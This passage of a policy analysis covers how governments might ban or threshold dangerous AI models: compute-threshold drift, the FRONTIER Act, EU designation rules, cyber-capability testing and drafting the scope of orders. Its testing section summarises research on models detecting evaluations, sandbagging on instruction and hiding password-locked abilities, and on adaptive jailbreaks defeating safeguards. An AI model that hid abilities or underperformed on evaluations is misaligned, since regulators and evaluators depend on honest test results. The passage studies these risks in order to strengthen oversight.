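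Models also use computation when they answer, which is called inference, and giving the same weights more time to work on a problem can make them considerably more capable. *Beyond Training* found that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. A regulator could therefore clear a model at the end of its training and later find that a well-funded user can make it much more capable by using more inference compute. But as Weil and colleagues note, if two models get the same inference compute, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Training compute is still useful for ranking models, even if it is a weaker guide than it used to be to what any one of them can do.

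*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection is strong against a law whose only trigger is a fixed number, but weaker if officials can update the threshold and have other ways to restrict a dangerous model.

### How fast a compute threshold drifts

Better algorithms and training data steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years.

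Many analyses put *r* at about 3. One source for this is a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses this estimate.

More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests of AI ability and arrived at about 6. In February 2026, Anson Ho raised his best guess to about 10 in his essay for Epoch AI, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. His estimate is the most useful recent one for a drafter because it covers all training compute, including post-training, which the published estimates don't fully capture.

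| Yearly fall in required compute | After one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold (older estimates) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

By Ho's best guess, a developer two years from now could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 1% of the compute. A law that still set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations would not cover the new model.

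These figures are rough. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and the published estimates he collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One reason is that developers rarely disclose their training compute, so researchers often have only a handful of models to compare. The estimates also rely on general benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed to do well on those benchmarks.

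The drift may also be slower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes one of the paper's comparisons, in which a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These experiments were tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds near 10²⁶.

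Researchers who look only at how quickly others catch up with an existing ability can get a faster rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute required halves every two months. Even at the low end of Ho's range, a threshold left unchanged for five years would be 32 times too high to cover the ability it was written for.

### A threshold that officials can only raise

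Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years and decide whether an increase was warranted.

There is a reasonable case for letting officials only raise the threshold. Training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold will catch more developers every year, including many whose models are well behind the frontier. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, says it focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. If the purpose is to follow the frontier, the threshold should rise. Small companies would also know that officials couldn't bring them under the law without a vote in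 Congress. Weil and colleagues identify fear of such overreach as one of the main barriers to giving agencies any power to update thresholds.

But the bill also addresses a fixed amount of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that can help cause such an incident is still dangerous when larger models exist. Better defences could justify raising the threshold somewhat, though defences against biological weapons develop slowly.

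The conflict appears in the bill's own criteria, under which the Under Secretary must set the threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Greater algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold, as *The Closing Window* (2026) argues. But an Under Secretary who found dangerous models below 10²⁶ operations could only publish the finding, not extend the law to cover them.

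The limit would be most harmful in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a "frontier model", defined as one above the compute threshold. To act against a smaller model, the Secretary would have to use another law, such as the export controls of June 2026. The smaller model's developer might then not get the procedural protections that the bill gives developers of larger models.

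Congress could lower the threshold itself, but it moves slowly. Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that a month later one of its cosponsors was still pressing for a committee session to amend it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September. By Ho's best guess, the compute needed for a given ability fell by about 30% in those eight weeks.

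A power to raise or lower the threshold would help only if officials used it often. If the bill allowed reductions but kept its present timetable, with a review every two years followed by 180 days' notice, a threshold could stay unchanged for two and a half years. The compute needed for a given ability would fall about 300-fold in that time, on Ho's best guess.

The EU's experience is also discouraging. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and allows it to raise or lower the number. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 it still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged it to act and tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ operations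 (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

A better version of section 3(f) would separate the bill's routine duties from its emergency power. Congress could keep the one-way rule for audits and reports, where the main worry is burdening companies that pose little danger. The emergency power should apply to any model that meets the bill's standard of imminent catastrophic risk, however little compute went into it. If Congress also wanted to let officials lower the general threshold, it could limit them with a purpose clause, as Weil and colleagues suggest. Such a clause might allow extensions only to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a specified risk.

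### A threshold first, then an order naming the model

A law can use a threshold to decide which models to monitor, and orders against named models to stop the few that prove dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would work this way. Every developer above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the government of serious safety incidents. The largest would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously. If that body concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue a temporary order against that model based on a written finding.

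This would answer several of the complaints about the June order. Officials would already hold technical information on the model and its closest rivals when they decided whether to act, and they would apply the same legal standard to all of them. They could still act quickly. The Secretary could still show favouritism in choosing which models to restrict, but a written finding about one model would make it harder to ignore an equally dangerous one.

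The warning system is the weak point. Only developers in the top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue, must hire an outside assessor, so only their models can trigger the mandatory referral. For other developers, the government would depend largely on what they chose to disclose about their own incidents.

The EU has a similar combination in force. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using other criteria set out in an annex to the law. This makes the drift less serious, because the law can still cover a dangerous model trained with less compute, even when the threshold is out of date.

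Designation brings duties but does not itself stop a release. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, testing models itself and requesting corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

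The European system is more flexible than the American bill, but it requires more work from officials. They have to identify dangerous models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations and also deal with every harmless model above that threshold. With tens of models above it, a regulator could spend much of its time reviewing developers' arguments for exemption.

### A published list

A government can also publish a general test together with a list of the models that meet it. The test provides the reason for listing a model, and cloud providers and app stores can check the list to see exactly what they have to block. Without the list, each of them would have to judge whether a model was above the threshold, and most have neither the information nor the expertise to do so.

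Anthropic's page of covered models is a small working example, though it is company policy and restricts the handling of data more than the release of models. Anthropic adds a model when its abilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and would create a higher risk if misused. The page lists each model's name and the date of its designation. The same rules then apply wherever customers use the model, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The test for adding a model is vague, which would matter more in a government ban on other people's models than it does in a company's rules for its own products.

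The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Such a list makes unequal treatment easy to spot, because a rival can point to a model that meets the test but isn't listed. It also gives a developer something definite to challenge if its model is listed by mistake.

Between updates, a list has the same gap as any named ban, because it doesn't cover new models that officials haven't yet added. A drafter can narrow that gap by making the general test binding on developers from the start and using the list only to instruct everyone else. A developer would then have to hold back a new model that clearly met the test, even before officials had listed it.

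### Which design fits which situation

A named ban is best when the danger is specific to one model and officials need to act within days. Examples include stolen weights and a fault that makes the model attack its users' systems. Before signing, officials should ask whether the same evidence would count against a competing product. In June 2026, Anthropic's tests suggested that it would, so an order against Anthropic alone was a poor fit for the jailbreak. A named order was a more natural response to the suspicion that a China-linked group had access to Mythos, because that concerned who was using one company's model.

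When several developers are approaching the same dangerous ability, a capability threshold is fairer than naming a model and lasts longer. A compute threshold can determine which developers have to test. The capability threshold requires reliable tests and enough time to write the rule. It is also the better choice for open-weight models, because the developer has to establish whether the model exceeds the threshold before publishing the weights.

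A compute threshold should rarely be the only basis for a ban. It might serve as a temporary measure if officials had good reason to fear the next generation of models but had no test they trusted. It would stop some harmless models, and officials would need to review it every few months.

For a permanent system of oversight, a threshold followed by a named order is the strongest of these designs if officials can also act against dangerous models below the threshold. It puts most of the routine work on a few large developers and reserves bans for models with specific evidence against them. A published list is worth adding when the ban depends on many cloud providers, app stores and file hosts. If only one developer runs the model on its own servers, a letter to that developer serves the same purpose.

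## Testing whether a model crosses the line

A rule against dangerous cyber abilities cannot be applied to a model until someone establishes that the model has them, and that finding becomes the evidence for the ban. The developer may contest the finding, rivals will want to know whether their own models would get the same result, and a court may ask what officials knew when they acted.

### From a feared harm to a finding

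Before a government can ban a model for helping people with little training break into hospital networks, it has to describe that harm precisely enough to test for it. AI companies already write such descriptions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous cyber ability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A model can reach "Critical" by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working attacks on them with no human help. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates significant help with known chemical or biological weapons from help with novel ones that could do far more damage.

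Officials can't test a model by having it attack a real hospital, so they need tasks that stand in for the harm. A quiz on network security is quick to mark, but a model can pass it without being able to break into any system. A simulated hospital network with realistic defences is much closer to a real target, but takes longer to build. OpenAI used real web browsers when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rating of Sol as below Critical depended heavily on the wording of its framework. If the criterion had been whether Sol could speed up a skilled attacker, the building blocks of an attack that Sol found might have counted towards a Critical rating.

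Testers should run each task with the safeguards on and again with them off. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have the same weights but very different cyber scores. As long as the safeguards hold, a hosted model's score with them on measures the capability available to the public. The score with them off measures the capability available to someone who steals the weights, or to anyone if the developer publishes them. A rule should therefore specify which score determines whether a model crosses the line. For an open-weight model, it should be the score without safeguards.

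The next step is to compare the result with what people can do using other tools. Officials then have to decide, and they can do more than ban or clear the model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a closed list of outcomes, each with written reasons: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power.

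Somebody else must be able to check whatever officials decide. The record should state the exact version of the model, the tools and time it had, and the number of attempts, and include the full logs. The developer should also keep a copy of the tested version, because a company can change a hosted model overnight, making the original result impossible to reproduce.

### What people can do without the model

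Banning a model that succeeds at 80 of 100 simulated hospital break-ins will protect very few hospitals if a free program succeeds at 78 of them.

Researchers call the extra ability that a model gives its users "uplift". They can measure it by giving one group the model and another group only the internet, then setting both the same task. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, asking people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. According to the model's system card, the group with Opus 4 scored 63% on average and the group without it scored 25%. The groups were small, and Anthropic could not say for certain whether the model had crossed its threshold for stricter safeguards, but it applied them as a precaution.

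Whether a model crosses the line can depend on what testers compare it with. OpenAI's framework compares the help a model gives with biological threats to the help available from tools in 2021. Keeping the date fixed makes gradual increases in dangerous abilities easier to notice. If testers compared each model only with the previous year's models, each increase might look small even when the total was large.

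To decide on a ban, officials also need to know what would change if this one model disappeared, so they need to compare it with what is available now. Drafters should ask for both comparisons, because a model can be far more dangerous than anything from 2021 and still add no danger beyond that of its current rivals. In that case the government has a real problem, but banning one model by name won't solve it. Anthropic's tests of the disputed Fable jailbreak were relevant because they compared Fable 5 with other models that were online the same month.

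Developers could abuse the comparison with current tools. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that banning its own model would achieve nothing. Officials can avoid this by testing close rivals together and grouping the models they could restrict at the same time.

### How much a score can prove

Suppose officials decide that a model crosses the line if it can solve at least half of all hospital break-in tasks of a certain kind. They build 100 such tasks, and the new model solves 46.

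The model's score of 46% is below the 50% line, but a different sample of 100 tasks would have produced a somewhat different score. For a share *p* measured on *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is √(0.46 × 0.54/100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 36% to 56%. Since 50% lies inside that range, the test result doesn't show which side of the line the model is on.

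| Tasks solved out of 100 | 95% interval | Position against a 50% line |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30.4% to 49.6% | Below |
| 46 | 36.2% to 55.8% | Undecided |
| 60 | 50.4% to 69.6% | Above |

Any score from 41 to 59 is too close to the line to show which side the model is on. Officials would need about 600 tasks to show that a model scoring 46% is really below the line.

The law therefore has to assign the burden of proof. Officials who must prove that a model is over the line can't stop one that scores 59, while a developer who must prove that its model is under the line can't release one that scores 41. It seems fair to put the burden on officials when they want to withdraw a hosted model that people already depend on. The developer should bear it for open weights, because nobody can undo the release if the test was wrong.

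The real uncertainty is often larger than the formula gives, because the formula treats the tasks as independent. If 20 of the simulated hospitals run the same software, a model that can break into one can probably break into most of the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks.

The rule must also set how many attempts the model gets at each task. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time looks weak if it gets one try. If the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. An attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked and can keep trying until one does, so a single-attempt score would understate the danger.

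Tests of safeguards have a related problem, because testers are trying to show that something almost never happens. Suppose 1,000 independent attempts to jailbreak a model all fail. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of that would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. So the testers still can't rule out a rate near 0.3%, and at that rate a million similar attempts would produce about 3,000 successes. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, they would need roughly 300,000 failures in a row.

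Even that calculation overstates the safeguard's protection, because skilled attackers don't make random attempts. They study each refusal, change their approach and share what works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

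Fable 5's safeguards held up better against bug bounty participants than against the UK's AI Security Institute. A test report is much more useful to a regulator if it states who attacked the safeguard, how skilled they were and what they knew about it.

### When a model can do more than its tests suggest

A successful break-in proves that the model can carry one out, at least under the test's conditions. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have given the model what it needed.

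In *Project Naptime*, Glazunov and Brand (2024), two security researchers at Google, showed how much a model's test score can depend on the tools it is given. They tested language models on a benchmark that Meta had published a few months earlier, but gave them some of the tools a human researcher would use, including a debugger and a way to run their own code. On one group of tasks involving a common kind of memory flaw, the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00. A regulator who relied on the original result would have cleared a model that could solve every task in the group.

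Testers can reduce this risk by giving a model good tools, a generous computing budget and some extra training on the kind of task being tested. They should also report how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, an attacker with a larger budget would do better.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

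Recognising a test matters most if the model then behaves differently. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and both did so while still scoring well on general ones. This shows that a model can score badly on a test of an ability it has, including when a dishonest developer wants to hide that ability. Both models were following instructions, so the result doesn't show that a model would do this by itself.

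Testers can sometimes uncover an ability that a model is hiding by training the model further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the ability. To use this method, government testers need permission to retrain the model, which ordinary customer access to a hosted model may not include.

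Some abilities appear only after release, when users write better tools, find better ways to phrase requests or pay for more computation per answer. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) found in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that most of the improvements of this kind they studied raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. De Mooy adds that risk increasingly comes from several models working together, which a test of one model doesn't capture.

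A model's clearance should expire after a fixed period, or sooner if the developer retrains the model or somebody publishes a tool that greatly improves its performance. The model would then need a new test.

### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

The US government has its own process for determining whether a model's cyber abilities cross a threshold. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It gave several agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber abilities. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the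 head of CISA.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If the model would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier version of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

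The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping people make biological weapons would not be covered. The order also does not specify what happens after the 30 days. Since it rules out mandatory licensing, officials who wanted to stop a release would need to invoke another legal power, and they could use the benchmark result as evidence. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

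A developer that disagrees with the NSA has little recourse. The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and it creates no rights enforceable in court.

### Secret tests and a public line

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A developer that had seen them could train its model to pass, or to fail and so stay below the threshold. Tasks built on unpatched flaws in real software would help attackers and might also reveal what the NSA can do.

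These reasons for secrecy are much weaker for the threshold. Publishing it would let a developer aim just below it, as with any public limit, but a developer that holds back a dangerous ability to stay under the threshold has done what the rule intended. Keeping it secret makes planning difficult. Skadden advises developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A company that can't tell whether its model is covered has to allow for that delay every time or risk a surprise just before launch.

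De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether their model will face a review. She points out that US export rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She proposes a public screen for AI models, based on computing power or capability and backed by classified tests.

An engineer can read the length of an encryption key off the design, but a developer can measure a model's cyber ability only after building it, and may then get a score like 46 out of 100. Publishing the line would still help a good deal. The government could describe the abilities that matter, the score that triggers a designation and the allowance for error, and release some retired tasks for practice. Developers could then estimate the result themselves and would need to ask the NSA only about close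 cases.

Asking officials is currently the main way for a developer to find out whether its model crosses the line. That suits companies that already have people in Washington. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Yet open-source developers most need the answer in advance, because they can't withdraw their weights after release.

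### The framework since August

The White House said it had finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 9 September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

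By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing for the records (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages in September. It had blacked out nearly everything of substance in them (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official index of these records, which includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government argued in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The refusal was the latest reported position as of early December 2026, and Bot Mutiny found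 no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed.

Of the 30 records in the index, 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model. The first message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework document and one day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. Officials were apparently choosing who could use covered models before they had finished the rules.

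The public has also lost one of its few sources of independent test results. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments, according to De Mooy.

### Outside checks on the tests

Under the order, the NSA's director decides both where the line is and which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and staff who know the field. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

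These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so they have no financial reason to go easy on a model, but they do depend on the government, including the defence department, which the NSA is part of. They would probably be good at finding technical errors, but might not reassure a developer that suspected political pressure.

Six AI companies have promised outside checks on their safety controls. On 29 September 2026, their heads or senior executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, each company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees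 all of this. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

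An auditor could still make a company's test results much better evidence by confirming that the company tested the version it released, gave the model proper tools and reported failures as well as successes. But the accord sends the auditors' findings to the company's own board and gives officials no right to demand them. A government that wanted to use an audit to justify a ban, or a developer that wanted to use one to resist it, would depend on the company's willingness to share the full report. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring referrals to the government.

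### Whether a jailbreak should be enough for a ban

Auditors can check whether a safeguard works as well as the developer believes, but no known safeguard works perfectly. If a model would cross the line without its filters, somebody will eventually get past them.

One answer is that a working bypass of a model's filters should be enough to take the model offline. If officials allowed the release only because the filters kept a dangerous ability from the public, the bypass removes their reason. They also can't tell on the first day how many people know the technique. A developer can switch a hosted model off in hours and back on after fixing the problem, but a hospital may not recover so easily from an attack. David Sacks took roughly this position in June.

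The opposing view is that such a rule would let officials ban any capable model at any time, because testers can find some flaw in any safeguard. Officials could then choose whom to punish and when. The rule would also discourage people from looking for flaws. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the Fable jailbreak, and a company that expects to lose its best product after such a report has a reason to stop inviting them. A shutdown also takes the model away from defenders, and it has no benefit if the jailbreak unlocks only what other tools already offer.

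The second answer is the better general rule, because knowing that a jailbreak works doesn't tell officials how much dangerous capability it exposes. They should therefore repeat the test using the jailbreak. Suppose the hospital model solves 70 tasks without its safeguards and 12 with them. If it solves 14 with the jailbreak, the difference is well within the margin of error, and the developer can patch the flaw while the model stays online. If it solves 68, the jailbreak has removed nearly all of the safeguards' effect. The model is then over the line for anyone who knows the technique, and officials should suspend it if current rivals can't do the same and the developer has no quick fix.

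Running those tests takes time, and a universal jailbreak could spread widely while officials wait for the results. The law could allow a suspension of a few days when the model is already known to cross the line without safeguards and officials have seen the jailbreak work on a seriously harmful task. The suspension should end automatically unless the new tests support extending it.

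## Drafting the scope

Once officials have evidence against a model, drafters have to specify which models the ban covers, which acts it forbids and whom it binds. Loose wording can leave the dangerous ability on the market, or deny access to the people who are fixing the model.

### How the June letter described the models

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 described the models it covered in two ways. One passage, which Harvard Law Review quotes, applied the licence requirement to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The instruction to Anthropic, which News Times reprints, referred to "the Mythos or Fable models".

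The wording with version numbers covers two products. The looser wording could also cover Claude Mythos Preview, the model from April, and any later version sold under either name. Anthropic took the narrow reading and said access to all its other models would continue. Nobody had to settle which reading was correct, because no new Mythos or Fable model came out during the 18 days. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used another term, "Covered Models", according to Axios. His withdrawal four days later went back to "the Mythos or Fable models", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. It would have been safer to define one term and use it in every letter.

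It is also unclear what "model" meant. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Anthropic therefore had no precedent for deciding whether a retrained or compressed copy was still "Claude Fable 5".

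### Six cases

The table below shows how four kinds of wording would apply to six models that might appear after a ban. The derivatives clause and the method of counting compute come from the FRONTIER Act. The table covers the case where the original model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and the ban binds whoever offers the new model.

| New model | June wording, with version numbers | Named ban with a derivatives clause | Compute threshold of 10²⁶ | Capability threshold |
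|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point release, such as Fable 5.1 | Probably not | Yes, if made from the old weights | Yes | If it tests above the line |
| Fine-tuned copy | Unclear | Yes | Yes | If it tests above the line |
| Compressed copy | Unclear | Yes | Yes | If enough of the ability survives |
| Model distilled from it | No | Yes, if developed after the order | Usually not | If it tests above the line |
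| Same weights behind stronger safeguards | Yes | Yes, unless the order makes an exception | Yes | Depends on whether testers leave the safeguards on |
| Rival of equal ability | No | No | If it also took more than 10²⁶ | Yes |

Officials will most often have to deal with point releases. They can't tell from a version number whether the developer trained the old weights further or built a new model from scratch. If an order relies on the number, the company can decide how far the ban extends by choosing what number to give its next release. The derivatives clause could also miss a replacement with entirely new weights. A drafter can close that gap by adding any model that the developer offers in place of the banned one.

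The June wording doesn't clearly cover fine-tuned and compressed copies, because their weights differ slightly from the original's. Officials would argue that a copy with a few altered weights is still Fable 5, and a company facing criminal penalties would dispute that. The compute threshold covers both kinds of copy only because the bill counts the original training run. If a law counted only the computation spent on the latest change, almost every copy would fall below the threshold.

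The order applied to Fable 5 with or without Anthropic's new classifier, so the version with stronger safeguards stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls.

Neither kind of named ban covers an equally capable rival. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview ten tries each at a multi-step simulated cyberattack. GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Mythos Preview three times, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Ten tries are far too few to show that either model was better. GPT-5.5 stayed available while the order was in force, and Lawfare reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the letter. Transformer concedes that none of this proves other models had caught up with Mythos.

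On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the ability that worried him was unique to one model, and whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). One of them, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that models of concern share and publish a control based on them. That would turn the ban on a named model into a threshold rule.

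A capability threshold gives the most sensible answers in the table, but somebody has to test every new copy. That is manageable for a handful of hosted models but impractical for an open-weight model that thousands of people can alter. A derivatives clause can fill this gap by creating a legal presumption that each copy of a model above the threshold is dangerous until its owner shows by testing that it isn't.

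### Modified and distilled models in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed derivatives clause of the laws and proposals discussed here. Unless the Secretary of Commerce specifies otherwise in writing, an emergency order against a model would also apply to modified copies of it and to some models that learned from it.

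The rule on modified copies covers any model made by changing the original's weights, such as by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantisation, pruning or merging. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely, and pruning removes weights that contribute little. The rule has no cut-off date or test of ability, so it covers copies fine-tuned a year before the order and copies that have lost the dangerous skill.

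A separate, narrower rule covers distillation. The order applies to a model "trained, in substantial part, on the outputs, weights, or internal representations" of the banned one, but only if its developer made it after the government served the order. Internal representations are the patterns of activity inside a model as it works on a request.

The cut-off date creates a loophole. Suppose a developer finishes distilling a student model on Monday, using 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the Secretary bans the teacher on Tuesday. The rule on distillation doesn't cover the student, because the student already existed. The Secretary can't add it to the order by name either, because section 8 only allows orders against models above 10²⁶ operations. The student could have the same dangerous ability as the teacher and remain legal under the bill. The order would have covered the student if the developer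 had started training on Wednesday, even if the developer had collected all the teacher's answers months earlier. The bill leaves open what happens to a training run under way on Tuesday.

A drafter could fix this by also covering earlier students if testing shows they have the ability that prompted the order. Developers might object that this punishes them for something that was lawful when they did it. But the order would only stop them from offering the student from then on, just as it stops the teacher's developer from offering the teacher.

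The words "in substantial part" will also cause arguments, because the bill doesn't define them. A thousand answers from the banned model would be a negligible share of a student model's training data, but they might account for most of its skill at a particular task. The bill should define the phrase by how much the banned model's answers improved the student at the dangerous task, since that improvement is what the government wants to prevent.

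The same words can also be read too broadly. A retailer might use the banned model to write sample conversations and then train a small customer service model on them. Under that reading, the order would apply to the small model even though it couldn't be used to attack anything. It could also apply to the developer's own next model, if the developer had used the banned model's answers in training. The Secretary can exempt such cases in the order, but would have to think of them during an emergency. It would be better for the law itself to exempt any model trained on a banned model's answers that tests well below the threshold.

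Even so, the rule improves on a compute threshold alone because it applies to "any model" trained on the banned one after the order, including those that used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### Copies that other people hold

The FRONTIER Act's clause on modified and distilled models does not mention who owns them. Under a separate paragraph, an emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who takes over their business. It also binds other people who know of the order and act "in concert or participation" with them.

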